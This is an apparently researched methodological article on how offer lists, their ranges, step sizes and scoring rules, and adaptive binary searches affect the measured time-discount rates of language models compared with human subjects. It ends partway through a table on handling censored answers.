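Either the equal ceilings or the timing of the payments could have produced these nearly flat rates. The Danish experiments put both payments in the future, with the earlier one typically a month away, so neither had the advantage of being immediate. The two experiments do not separate the effect of the ceilings from that of the timing.

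### A list that runs down to zero

In their 2024 test, Ross and colleagues held the delayed reward at $1,000 and lowered the immediate sum S to zero. As S approaches zero, the ratio 1,000/S and the implied discount rate grow without limit, so the list of offers has no finite ceiling in the usual sense.

In practice the ceiling depends on the smallest positive sum, which the paper does not give. If it was $1, the ceiling would be about 8,290% a year at a delay of one month but only 13.8% at 50 years. A model with a discount rate of 14%, which is lower than the average rate in the Danish experiment, could therefore turn down $1,000 in 50 years for $1 now.

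The last comparison, $0 now against $1,000 later, has no implied rate because no discount rate, however high, can explain choosing $0. Ross and colleagues used it as a test of competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 failed because they preferred $0 now to some positive amount in the future. Two other models failed because their valuations did not fall consistently with delay. The remaining three of the nine, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, passed.

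Including an immediate offer of $0 helps show whether something other than discounting is producing a model's answers. A model that always picked the immediate option would look extremely impatient on a list that stopped at $1, but no finite discount rate can explain choosing $0 now over a positive amount later. A list that raises the delayed amount instead has no equivalent end point, because a high enough discount rate could explain refusing any finite sum.

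All three models that passed discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 study by Rachlin and colleagues, whose design Ross and colleagues had adapted. These results are hard to compare with the single-digit rates that Fish and colleagues found for most of the newer models they tested, because the two studies used different models, discounting formulas, delays, sums and wording. The hyperbolic formula also fitted Gemini less well, explaining 57% of the variation, compared with 99% for GPT-4 and 97% for GPT-4 Turbo.

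### Whether the range changes the answers

The range of offers limits what a researcher can record, and with people it may also influence the choices themselves. Harrison and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. People may be drawn toward the middle of an ordered table whatever their true preferences, and they may take the values at the two ends as a hint about what the experimenter considers reasonable.

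Hermann and Musshoff (2016), in *Anchoring effects in experimental discount rate elicitation*, tested whether the range of offers influences the discount rates people state. Every participant completed two lists with different ranges of later payments, in random order. Participants who began with the lower range stated lower discount rates than those who began with the wider one, and real payments did not change this effect. Because the two groups differed only in the order of the lists, the researchers concluded that the range of the first list had anchored people's decisions.

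Such effects probably vary in size between settings. Measured discount rates appear to be less sensitive to the format of a list than measured attitudes to risk. Harrison and colleagues tested for framing by shifting the steps of a list toward its upper or lower end, but they did this only for choices between gambles, not for the lists that measured discount rates.

Some psychologists shuffle the order of the offers to prevent anchoring. Harrison and colleagues object that shuffling makes the task harder for people and only turns any pull toward the middle of the table into noise. Neither objection matters much for a language model that gets each comparison in a separate conversation, because the prompt contains one offer, with no table around it and no earlier offers to anchor the answer. Fish and colleagues used single comparisons, so the ends of their lists could limit the scores but could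 not have given the model a hint.

Adding one of 36 names for the user to the prompt had no significant effect on scores, while the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation. This is reassuring about small changes of wording, but it isn't evidence about the effect of displaying a whole list in the prompt.

Anchoring is a more serious possibility in the format that Mazyaki and colleagues used, where the model reads all eight questions and names the one at which it would switch. One could test for it by giving one group of fresh conversations a list from $101 to $120 and another a list from $101 to $200, both with one-dollar steps and a one-year delay. Without anchoring, a model that switches at $110 on the shorter list should do the same on the longer one. If its switch point rises with the top of the list, the range is affecting the preference that the test is supposed to measure.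 Extending the list to get past a ceiling would then raise the measured rate even for models that the shorter list had not censored.

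## How the spacing of offers changes the measured distribution

Researchers can make an offer list "finer" in three ways. They can subdivide the range by putting new offers between the existing ones, or extend it by adding offers above the current maximum. They can also show the model more rows at once, which usually happens when they subdivide or extend the range but can change the answers by itself. Only extending the range helps measure the discount rate of a model that has refused every offer.

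### Subdividing the range

Suppose six models have true discount rates of 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 11% and 12%, an average of 5.2%. A researcher tests them with two offers, whose implied rates are 10% and 20%, and assumes that no model has a negative rate. Four models accept both offers, so the researcher places them between 0% and 10% and records the midpoint, 5%. The other two refuse the first offer and accept the second, and the researcher records 15% for each. The recorded average is

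(4 × 5 + 2 × 15)/6 = 8.3%

The midpoint overstates each of the six rates by 2 to 4 percentage points because they all happen to lie in the lower half of their brackets, not because any model made a mistake. Rates of 8%, 8%, 9%, 9%, 18% and 19% would have produced the same answers and the same 8.3%, although their true average is 11.8%.

Subdividing the range reduces the error:

| Spacing of offers | Offers up to 20% | Recorded mean | Recorded median | Recorded standard deviation | Means that fit the answers |
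|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | 8.3% | 5.0% | 4.7 points | 3.3% to 13.3% |
| 5 points | 4 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 4.7 points | 3.3% to 8.3% |
| 2.5 points | 8 | 5.0% | 2.5% | 4.5 points | 3.8% to 6.3% |
| True values | | 5.2% | 2.5% | 4.5 points | |

A midpoint, or an average of midpoints, can be wrong by at most half the spacing between offers. The standard deviation barely changes in this example because the six rates form two groups that even the coarse list separates. If all six rates had been between 1% and 9%, the two-offer list would have given 5% for every model and a standard deviation of zero.

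Harrison and colleagues gave 253 Danish participants a table of choices that placed a typical person's discount rate in a bracket 5 to 7 percentage points wide. The software then offered new choices inside each person's bracket, which cut the median width to 0.05 points. The estimated mean rate also rose by 3.1 points. People's rates may have lain towards the upper ends of their original brackets, or the second table may have influenced their answers. Everyone saw the coarse table first, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

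### Extending the range

We now add two models with rates of 34% and 63%. Both refuse the 20% offer, so their answers are censored. The next table compares four lists, with censored answers top-coded at 20%.

| List | Offers | Recorded mean | Recorded median | Recorded standard deviation | Censored models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-point spacing up to 20% | 2 | 11.3% | 10.0% | 6.5 points | 2 of 8 |
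| 2.5-point spacing up to 20% | 8 | 8.8% | 7.5% | 7.6 points | 2 of 8 |
| 10-point spacing up to 80% | 8 | 18.8% | 10.0% | 20.0 points | None |
| 2.5-point spacing up to 80% | 32 | 15.9% | 7.5% | 20.7 points | None |
| True values | | 16.0% | 7.0% | 20.5 points | |

With eight offers, the researcher can divide the existing range more finely or extend it. Finer spacing leaves both impatient models censored and lowers the measured mean from 11.3% to 8.8%, further from the true value. The coarse midpoints had overstated the low rates, which partly offset the understatement of the high rates caused by top-coding. Finer spacing corrects only the overstatement. Extending the range distinguishes the two censored models and roughly triples the standard deviation.

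Changing the spacing of the offers changes the median, but extending their range does not, because the two censored models are in the upper half of the distribution whatever their exact rates. If more than half of the models were censored, extending the range could also change the median.

Spacing can also affect the value researchers assign to a censored answer. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012), in *Interpreting Time Horizon Effects in Inter-Temporal Choice*, offered Germans returns of up to 50% a year in steps of 2.5 points. They coded anyone who never chose to wait at 52.5%, one step above the last offer. Another group saw offers of up to 100% in steps of 5 points, so they coded anyone in that group who never chose to wait at 105%. Their regressions corrected for the censoring, but a plain average of the codes would have changed with the design of the list.

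### More rows mean more chances for an error

A longer list also gives random errors more chances to affect the result. Suppose a model prefers the immediate option throughout but has an independent 2% chance of error in each row. The chance of at least one delayed answer in n rows is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 9.6% for 5 rows and 63.6% for 50.

If the researcher scores the list by its first delayed choice, each of these errors looks like a switch. In the 50-row list, the false switch comes at row 21 on average. Suppose each row offers $100 now or a larger amount in a year, rising from $101 in the first row to $150 in the last. A switch at row 21 then implies a discount rate of about 19%, but the model's true rate is at least 40.5%, since without the error it would have refused even the $150.

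Researchers can instead count the delayed choices and place the switch as if all of them had come at the top of the list, so that one delayed choice out of 50 means a switch at row 50. Or they can use best fit and choose the switch point that contradicts the fewest answers. The three rules treat the same errors quite differently:

| Scoring rule | False switch, 5 rows | False switch, 50 rows | Average place of the false switch in 50 rows |
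|---|---|---|---|
| First delayed choice | 9.6% | 63.6% | Row 21 |
| Number of delayed choices | 9.6% | 63.6% | Row 49 |
| Best fit, with ties scored as no switch | 2.0% | 2.0% | Row 50 |

Counting correctly puts the rate close to the ceiling but makes a censored answer look exact. Best fit mostly avoids this. If the only delayed answer is in row 21, a switch there would contradict the 29 immediate answers that follow, while "no switch" contradicts just one answer. A false switch appears only if delayed answers outnumber immediate ones at the end of the list, nearly always because of an error in the last row. Such an error is about as likely in a short list as in a long one, and a researcher can guard against it by repeating the last question.

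The scoring rules also give different results for a model that does switch. Suppose it should take the immediate option in the first 25 rows and the delayed option in the last 25, again with 2% errors. Scoring by the first delayed choice records the switch too early 39.7% of the time, which makes the model look more patient than it is. Errors in the later rows can't balance this, because the rule ignores every answer after the first delayed one.

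Counting has no such bias for a switch in the exact middle, but it pulls other switches towards the middle. If a share s of the rows should get a delayed answer and the error rate is e, the expected share of delayed answers is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = s + e(1 − 2s)

For a model that should never wait, s is zero and the recorded share is e. The shift is then 2% of the list's length at a 2% error rate and 10% at a 10% error rate, whether the list has 5 rows or 50.

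But errors are more likely in some rows than in others. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), Shubatt and Yang gave people choices between phone plans and repeated some of them. People contradicted themselves about 5% of the time when one plan came close to being better on every feature, and more than four times as often in the hardest comparisons. If models behave similarly, errors will be more common near the switch point, where subdividing adds rows. Recording the switch one narrow row too early barely changes the measured rate, however. An error far from the switch point would be rarer but could change the rate much more under the first-choice rule.

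In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann treat never switching, like switching repeatedly, as a sign of a high error rate. They studied what people in South Africa would pay for things rather than how they discount delayed money, but careless answering can lead someone to choose the same option throughout either kind of list.

### A list with steps of 89 percentage points

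Mazyaki and colleagues used a short list with very wide brackets. In each of eight questions, the model chose between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment fell from 20 cents to 13 cents, one cent at a time. Both payments were in the future, so the wait that counts is the three weeks between them, and the implied rate at 19 cents is

ln(20/19)/(3/52) = 88.9%

The same calculation gives the other rates:

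| Question | Payment in one week | Implied rate | Discount rate if the model first waits here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cents | 0% | 0% or less |
| 2 | 19 cents | 89% | 0% to 89% |
| 3 | 18 cents | 183% | 89% to 183% |
| 4 | 17 cents | 282% | 183% to 282% |
| 5 | 16 cents | 387% | 282% to 387% |
| 6 | 15 cents | 499% | 387% to 499% |
| 7 | 14 cents | 618% | 499% to 618% |
| 8 | 13 cents | 747% | 618% to 747%, or higher |

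The first step is 89 percentage points and the last is 129. None of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested had a one-month rate above 24.8%. If those rates carried over to this list, every model would first choose to wait at question 2, and midpoint scoring would give them all a rate of about 44%.

The last row is ambiguous because the response format had no option for a model that would never wait. If such a model answered 8, its answer would look the same as a real switch at the last question.

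The study covered twelve models, two each from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba, under twelve instructions. It mainly measured how much a model's average discount factor changed between an instruction to be future-oriented and one to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33, from 0.95 down to 0.62, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came near it. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted more steeply when told to think about the future.

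The two responsive models also became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient in a disaster. No model responded to being cast as someone in Iran, the United States or Europe. The abstract mentions a comparison with a sample of human decision-makers, but the paper describes no human participants and reports no human results.

If a model's answers change under the two opposite instructions, that is good evidence that it can use the list, because its answers have to move across several wide brackets. Unchanged answers are harder to interpret, because a model whose rate rose from 5% to 60% when told to favour the present would answer "question 2" both times. Grok-3 and Gemma gave identical answers in every trial, which Mazyaki and colleagues interpret as rigidity, but wide brackets could also produce this result. Wide brackets could also explain why no differences between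 countries appeared, unless those differences were enormous. They can't explain the scattered answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, because coarse spacing hides variation rather than creating it.

The discount factor of 0.95 is the ratio of 19 cents to 20, so it appears to cover the three weeks between the payments. On that reading, 0.95 corresponds to a rate of 89%, the top of the bracket for a model that first waits at question 2. The lowest factor, 0.62, corresponds to about 829%, which is above the list's ceiling. Treating these factors as annual would greatly underestimate the implied impatience.

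The models' explanations suggest they judged the amounts in cents rather than the annual rates. Gemini switched at question 6 and called a 33% return over three weeks, which is nearly 500% a year, a reasonable benchmark. DeepSeek answered 7 one time and 5 another, and described both as plausible human responses, though the annual rates they imply differ by at least 112 percentage points.

When the later payment is only 20 cents, offers in whole cents can't be spaced in smaller steps. With a later payment of $20, a one-cent step near the bottom of the list would be about 0.9 points. But the larger sum might itself change the answers, since people tend to discount large amounts less steeply than small ones.

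### The pull towards the middle of a list

The design of a list can also change the choices themselves. Harrison and colleagues tested this with lists of gambles in which the chance of winning the better prize rose from row to row. The standard list had ten rows, from 10% to 100% in equal steps. One six-row version had more of its rows at low chances (10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100%), and another had more at high chances (30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%).

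Average measured risk aversion was 0.67 on the standard list, 0.43 on the version weighted towards low chances and 0.91 on the version weighted towards high ones. People's choices shifted towards the middle row of the table they saw. Both altered versions had six rows, so the number of rows alone can't explain why the results moved in opposite directions. After adjustment for differences between participants, only the increase on the high-chance version remained statistically significant.

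Shubatt and Yang offer an explanation that also covers delayed payments. In their theory, a person has only a noisy sense of which of two options is better, and the noise grows when the options are hard to compare. The person can easily rank the amounts in a list against one another but may struggle to compare any of them with a payment at another date. If that comparison gives no information at all, every switch point seems equally likely. With n rows there are n + 1 possible answers, including never switching, and the average is

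(1 + 2 + … + (n + 1))/(n + 1) = (n + 2)/2

which is the middle of the list. As the comparison becomes easier, the answer approaches the true switch point.

Applied to delayed offers against $100 now, the theory separates the effects of subdividing and extending. Here is where a chooser with no ability to compare the dates would switch, on average:

| Amounts offered in one year | Rows | Average switch | Implied rate there |
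|---|---|---|---|
| $101 to $120, in $1 steps | 20 | Row 11, $111 | 10.4% |
| $100.50 to $120, in 50-cent steps | 40 | Row 21, $110.50 | 10.0% |
| $101 to $140, in $1 steps | 40 | Row 21, $121 | 19.1% |

Subdividing the range evenly doubles the number of rows but hardly moves the middle of the list. Extending the range nearly doubles the measured rate of a chooser whose answers contain no information about discounting. Subdividing the range unevenly also moves the middle, towards the part that gets the extra rows, as in the lists of gambles.

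The evidence from discount-rate lists is less clear. In 2012, Dohmen and colleagues compared two twenty-row lists with a one-month delay, given to different groups of about 500 people each. One list rose to 50% a year in steps of 2.5 points, and the other rose to 100% in steps of 5 points. The measured distributions were similar at low rates, but from around the middle of the narrower range, the group that saw the 50% list looked more patient. A pull towards the middle of the list would have this effect. But this group had already answered a twelve-month list, while the other group started with the one-month list. Dohmen and colleagues accept that the order, the upper limit or both could be responsible.

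The row where the questions begin also affects the measured switch point. Tione, in *New Journal Paper on "Elicitation bias in Multiple Price Lists"*, summarizes an experiment in which 906 farmers in rural Malawi each completed 20 lists. Going row by row from the top or bottom biased the switch points by up to 0.4 standard deviations, while starting at a random row biased them by at most 0.08. Averaged over many people, random starting rows also keep the answers from all being pushed in the same direction.

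### Whether language models show these effects

No published study appears to have varied the step size or the number of rows in a discount-rate list for a language model. The closest evidence comes from *PriceBench* (2026), which had models choose what to book. It estimated how they weigh price against quality from choices between two options, then used the estimates to predict choices among five. The predictions were right 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Preferences measured in pairs therefore partly carry over to larger sets, but an offer list differs from those sets because each row is still a choice between two options, with the other rows as context.

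The same benchmark changed the prompt format for six models, for example by listing the price first or by asking for reasoning before the answer. No model reversed its general preference for lower prices or better reviews where the researchers could still estimate both effects. This is a weak test of whether prompt format affects a model's discount rate, because the rate could double while the model still preferred more money and shorter waits.

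Putting each offer in a separate prompt should remove the part of the effect that comes from seeing the whole list. In Shubatt and Yang's theory, a person choosing between two options makes errors but still picks the better one more than half the time. These errors alone therefore don't change the amount at which the person picks each option half the time.

Even with separate prompts, errors accumulate with the number of prompts if the researcher scores by the first delayed choice, and position bias can remain. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) swapped the two options in each prompt and found that all three models it analysed still had an order bias, though it was smaller than in less capable models.

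A direct test could use the three lists above, which run from $101 to $120 or $140, and show each one whole in some conversations and split into separate prompts in others. Comparing the two lists that end at $120 would isolate the effect of subdividing, including the extra rows it brings. Comparing the two 40-row lists would hold the number of rows fixed while changing the range and the step. The researcher could score only the whole-dollar offers from $101 to $120, which all three lists contain, so that bracket width doesn't affect either comparison. Any difference that appeared with the whole lists but not with the separate prompts would be an effect of the display.

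## Searching for the offer at which a model switches

A search chooses each offer based on the model's previous answer, rather than fixing all the offers in advance as a list does. It therefore needs far fewer questions to cover the same range, so a researcher can set a much higher ceiling on the offers.

### Halving the range

Binary search starts from two delayed amounts, one that the model refuses and a larger one that it accepts. The researcher tests the amount halfway between them, which replaces the smaller amount if the model refuses it and the larger amount if the model accepts it. The researcher repeats this until the switch lies between two amounts a dollar apart.

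Suppose the immediate option is $31 and the delay is 7 days. The model turns down a delayed $31 but accepts a delayed $620. The researcher doesn't know that it accepts any delayed offer of $100 or more.

| Question | Range still open | Amount tested | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31 to $620 | $325 | Waits |
| 2 | $31 to $325 | $178 | Waits |
| 3 | $31 to $178 | $104 | Waits |
| 4 | $31 to $104 | $67 | $31 now |
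| 5 | $67 to $104 | $85 | $31 now |
| 6 | $85 to $104 | $94 | $31 now |
| 7 | $94 to $104 | $99 | $31 now |
| 8 | $99 to $104 | $101 | Waits |
| 9 | $99 to $101 | $100 | Waits |

Nine answers place the switch between $99 and $100, which puts the hyperbolic k between 0.313 and 0.318 per day. Each question halves the range, so narrowing a range of W dollars to one dollar takes at most log₂W questions, rounded up. Here W is 589, so the search takes at most ten questions.

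One more question doubles the range that a search can cover, so a high ceiling costs very little:

| Top offer, against $31 now | Questions in a search | Questions in a full $1 list | Highest k, 7 days | Highest k, 160 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $620 | 10 | 588 | 2.71 | 0.119 |
| $6,200 | 13 | 6,168 | 28.4 | 1.24 |
| $62,000 | 16 | 61,968 | 286 | 12.5 |
| $620,000 | 20 | 619,968 | 2,857 | 125 |

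This search doesn't work if the model refuses the top offer, because there is no accepted amount to start from. The answer is then censored, just as it would be on a list. The researcher can keep doubling the top offer, to $1,240, $2,480 and so on, until the model accepts, and then search between the last refused offer and the accepted one. If the model never accepts, the researcher has to stop at some point and report the highest refused offer as a lower bound.

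### The Kirby questionnaire

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used both a fixed list and a search on the same models. Their list was the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, developed by the psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues, which has 27 items in nine groups of three with roughly equal k. According to *Differential relationships between discount rates and health behaviors*, the delays range from 7 to 186 days, the larger rewards from $25 to $85, and k from 0.00016 to 0.25 per day. The questionnaire therefore cannot distinguish between values of k above 0.25, and its usual scoring assigns them all the maximum. In *Dimensions of Impulsivity in Gambling Disorder*, a person who takes the immediate reward on every item gets a k of 0.25.

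The models included two from Alibaba's small open-weight Qwen3 models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each played both the default 35-year-old and a 36-year-old heroin user in outpatient treatment, modelled on the patients in a 1999 study by Kirby and colleagues. The Qwen models replied "now" or "later" without any reasoning.

| Respondent | k per day | Answers that fit that k |
|---|---|---|
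| Qwen3-4B, default role | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin-user role | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, default role | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin-user role | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Gemini | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Claude | 0.0016 | 93% |
| Human controls, 1999 | 0.013 | 96% |
| Human heroin patients, 1999 | 0.025 | 94% |

On these scores, the models discount three to eight times less steeply than the human controls. All the models meet the 80% consistency threshold that *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* sets for accepting a person's score.

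### What the search found

The search tested delayed rewards of up to 20 times each item's immediate reward. The researchers allowed up to 20 steps, enough to search a range of a million dollars to the nearest dollar, so the results were limited by the cap on delayed rewards, not by the number of steps. They also added a second condition in which the model reasoned before answering.

| Model and role | No switch found, one-word answers | No switch found, reasoning first |
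|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 1 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 3 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, default | 19 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 18 of 27 | 14 of 27 |

Of the 216 searches, 111 found no switch. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this a "strikingly different picture" from the questionnaire, which had made the models look very patient.

Only four conditions have both questionnaire and search results, the ones in which a Qwen model gave one-word answers. Gemini and Claude took the questionnaire but not the search, and no reasoning condition has a questionnaire score. The most striking refusals in the paper, including the refusal of $620 in a week, all come from reasoning runs. These refusals can't be compared with questionnaire scores from the same conditions, and they could have occurred because reasoning changed the choices.

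Within the shared conditions, the search and the questionnaire gave different results for Qwen3-4B. In its default role, the model switched on 26 of 27 items, with a median k of 0.018, which is seven times its questionnaire score and above the human controls' 0.013.

Both figures can be right if the model has no single k. For example, a chooser might wait for any reward at least 20% larger, however long the delay. Its questionnaire answers would fit a k of 0.0016 perfectly, because the 18 items that offer at least 20% more are also the 18 with the highest implied k. A search would find a different k at each delay, from 0.029 at 7 days down to 0.001 at 186 days. The average over the 27 items would be 0.0078, almost five times the questionnaire score. Using whole-dollar amounts widens the gap. On the item that offers $11 now or a larger reward in 7 days, even a switch at $12, the next whole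 dollar, gives a k of 0.013.

### Missing switches at both ends

The 19 searches without a switch for Qwen3-8B in its default role look like 19 complete refusals. At least eight of them can't be.

The model's questionnaire score was k = 0.0016, and 25 of its 27 answers fit that score. A chooser with this k takes the immediate reward on the nine items with a lower implied k. Even if the two answers that don't fit were also immediate choices, the model took the immediate reward on at most 11 items, so at least eight of the 19 searches were on items where it had already chosen the delayed reward. The delayed rewards in the questionnaire are at most 2.75 times the immediate ones, far below the cap. With the randomness off, the same question should get the same answer each time.

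On those eight or more items, the model either waited at every amount or accepted the original reward and refused a larger one. The first seems more likely, because in the heroin-user role with reasoning, the same model chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. It also waited on 22 of the 27 original items in that condition, so at least nine of its 14 missing switches there can't be complete refusals either.

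"No boundary found" therefore covers some answers that place k above the ceiling and others that probably place it at or below zero. The label is meant to indicate extreme present bias, but a model that always waits shows the opposite. This ambiguity also makes it hard to interpret the fall from 19 missing switches to 15 when Qwen3-8B reasoned first. The model might have refused delayed offers less often, or it might have stopped choosing to wait when there was nothing to gain.

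The evidence for widespread refusal is better for Qwen3-4B. In the published examples from its reasoning runs, it takes the immediate reward at the cap, often with a stock sentence about immediate access to money. Even for this model, a count of refusals at the cap would be more useful than a count of missing switches.

### "Infinite effective k"

Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe a refusal of 20 times the immediate reward as "infinite effective k". The arithmetic gives a finite bound. When Qwen3-4B took $31 now over $620 in 7 days, its choice implied

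k ≥ (620/31 − 1)/7 = 19/7 = 2.71 per day

A chooser with exactly that k values a reward a week away at 5% of its face value. That k is over 100 times that of the human heroin patients.

At longer delays, refusing an offer at the same cap sets a much weaker lower bound on the discount rate. Refusing 20 times the money in 160 days shows only that the rate is at least 19/160, or 0.119 per day. A person with the questionnaire's top score of 0.25 would also refuse that offer. On the 12 of 27 items with delays of 80 days or more, the highest lower bound the search can establish is below that top score.

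One search shows how much the label depends on the cap. In the heroin-user role with reasoning, Qwen3-4B took $47 now over $924 in 160 days but waited for $925, just below the cap of $940. That switch corresponds to a k of 0.117. An average human control, with a k of 0.013, would have switched at about $145.

If the cap had been 19 times the immediate reward, or $893, this search would have missed the switch at $925 and ended in "no boundary found". According to the paper's description, k would then have been treated as infinite instead of 0.117. The model switched in only two other searches in that condition. The published mean, median and maximum (0.226, 0.117 and 0.511) imply that the third k was about 0.05. Without the $925 switch, the mean would have risen to about 0.28, even though the model would have been no less patient.

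With the randomness off, even a perfectly coherent chooser would switch between two neighbouring amounts. The paper treats such one-dollar reversals as a sign that the model lacks a coherent preference, but the model's written reasoning is better evidence. That reasoning supported taking the $47 in both cases, in nearly the same words, yet the model gave opposite answers.

### How a wrong answer misleads the search

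Binary search never returns to a half that it has discarded. If the model in the first example had wrongly refused the $325, the search would have moved to the range from $325 to $620. The model would then have accepted every later offer, and the search would have ended at $326, giving a k of 1.36 instead of 0.32. The record would not reveal the mistake, because all the later answers would be consistent with it. A wrong answer to the ninth question would have moved the result by only one dollar. If each question has an independent 2% chance of error, about 17% of nine-question searches contain at least one error.

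The answer at the cap matters most because it determines whether there is a switch to look for. In another reasoning run, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait for $280, exactly 20 times as much. If the written preference was the real one, the search recorded an acceptance that should have been a refusal. The switch at $925 may also be a mistake, since a search tends to finish just under the cap when a model refuses almost every offer and accepts one or two very large ones by accident.

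The search can fail even without random error if a model's choices aren't monotone. A model that accepts delayed rewards of $100 to $400 but rejects larger ones as implausible would refuse the $620, and the search would record no switch. *Sparks of Rationality* reports irregular choices, so this is a practical concern.

One remedy is to repeat each question and keep the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a number of repetitions that is always sufficient,

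R ≥ ln(n/δ)/(½ − α)²

where n is the number of questions, α the chance of a wrong answer and δ the acceptable chance that the whole search goes wrong. For ten questions and a δ of 5%, that is 23 repetitions if α is 2% and 530 if α is 40%. The formula is cautious. At a 2% error rate, a majority of three answers is wrong only about once in 850 questions.

The formula assumes independent answers, so it doesn't apply to tests with the randomness switched off, like the searches above. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) also set the temperature to zero when they gave 35 models a series of delay choices and other psychological tasks. Repeating a question only helps if the researcher turns the randomness back on or varies the prompt, for instance by swapping the order of the options, which affects some Qwen models' answers a good deal.

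*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) allows for the extra errors near the switch by looking for an amount whose acceptance probability is close to the target, here 50%, rather than for the exact dollar. The method is mainly Bayesian. It gives every bracket a weight, asks about the amount that splits the total weight in half, then raises the weights on the side the answer supports and lowers the rest. If answers are right 90% of the time, it multiplies the supported weights by 1.8 and the others by 0.2. No weight drops to zero, so later answers can outweigh an early mistake.

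In their simulations, this needed fewer questions than simple repetition once there were at least 1,000 candidates, and 2.3 times fewer with a billion. The range from $31 to $620 has only 589 one-dollar brackets, so repetition should be good enough.

A full sweep takes more queries than a search but can reveal patterns that the search would miss. Ross and colleagues tested 217 combinations of amount and delay 100 times each, or 21,700 answers per model. A compromise that takes fewer queries is to run the search and then test perhaps 20 amounts spread across the whole range. If the model refuses amounts well above the switch that the search found, it switches more than once.

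The third remedy is to fit a curve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and various later amounts, and fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the choices at each delay. The amount where the curve crosses 50% is the estimated switch point. GPT-4o's switch points followed the hyperbolic formula closely. Every answer contributes to the fit, so one mistake usually moves the estimate only a little. The fit still needs choices of both kinds, because if the model always takes the $1,000, the data place no upper limit on the switch point.

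### Whether enormous offers remain believable

Qwen3-4B's written reasons show no suspicion of a scam, though a sensible person might suspect one if offered an extra $589 for waiting a week. When the delayed reward was $85, the reasons included inflation and missed opportunities, but the response also mentioned that both payments were guaranteed. At $620, the only reason given was immediate access to the money. These reasons are weak evidence of what caused the choices, because the model's reasoning sometimes supported one option when it chose the other.

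Studies of people have partly addressed this problem. *Examining relationships between delay and probability discounting and perceived stress* told participants to choose as if the rewards were certain. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between $450 now and $900 now, and treated a choice of the $450 as a sign of inattention or an unusual attitude to money. The same check would work for a model that refuses every delayed reward. If it also takes $31 now over $620 now, the delay isn't the reason for its choices.

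A researcher can also reach a high k without a large sum by shrinking the immediate reward. A choice between $4.25 now and $85 in 7 days has the same implied k, 2.71, as one between $31 now and $620 in 7 days. The sum is no longer implausible, but the return still is, because the delayed reward is still 20 times the immediate one. The smaller stakes may also affect the choice.

### Adaptive methods for people

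The iterative price list that Harrison and colleagues used in Denmark works like a short binary search, with a whole table of choices at each step. *Elicitation using multiple price list formats* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2006) gives as one of the main complaints about price lists that they reveal only an interval. The iterative version addresses this by narrowing that interval, but it can't supply an upper end if the interval has none.

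Psychologists often vary the delay instead. *Playing a video game is more than mere procrastination* describes the five-trial adjusting-delay task, which starts with a choice between $50 now and $100 in three weeks. Choosing the $50 shortens the next delay, and choosing the $100 lengthens it. The first adjustment moves the delay eight places on a roughly logarithmic scale. Five answers lead to one of 32 delays, which range from one hour to 25 years according to Stein and colleagues.

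Because the later reward is always twice the earlier one, k is 1 divided by the delay at which the person is indifferent. On this scale, k ranges from about 0.0001 to 24 per day. Five questions can therefore measure values of k almost nine times higher than the $620 offer can, without offering more than $100. A model that took the $50 every time would still finish at the one-hour end, and the scale's limit could be mistaken for its measured discount rate.

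Stein and colleagues used a six-trial version with 64 delays between 4 seconds and 90 years. They then built a second task from each person's result. Some results produced unrealistic waits, so they repeated their analysis without those people.

Bayesian question selection chooses the delay and the amount together. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* (Ahn, Gu and colleagues, 2020) compared it with a staircase, a method that searches for the switching amount separately at each of seven delays. After every answer, the Bayesian software updated its estimates of k and of how consistently the person chose, then picked the question predicted to be most informative. Among 58 students, results from the two Bayesian sessions on a first visit agreed closely (a reliability of 0.9) after seven questions, while the staircase had not reached that level after all 42 of its questions.

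The most informative questions are often the hardest, so the researchers mixed in easy ones to avoid tiring people. A model asked each question in a fresh conversation doesn't tire, but its answers are probably least reliable on the hard questions, where the two offers are close in value.

These methods also need limits on the discount rate, k. Ahn and colleagues first capped k at 0.1 for patients with substance use disorders, and some patients' estimates reached the cap. After 15 patients, they raised the cap to 1, and none of the estimates for the remaining 20 reached it.

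In a Bayesian method, the prior, which is the distribution of k assumed before any answers come in, can also act as a softer ceiling on the estimate. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for designing such experiments, includes a discounting example whose prior centres on a k of about 0.014 and gives values above 2.71 a probability of about 1 in 4,300. If a model refused every offer, the software would still return a finite estimate of k, and its size would depend largely on the prior.

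## Estimating discount rates when some answers are censored

Suppose a researcher tests ten models with offers whose implied rates run up to 20%. Six models switch, at rates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 6%, 7% and 12%, and the other four refuse every delayed offer. If the spacing is fine enough to treat the six rates as exact, the average for the whole group depends on what the researcher does with the four censored models:

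| Treatment of the four censored models | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
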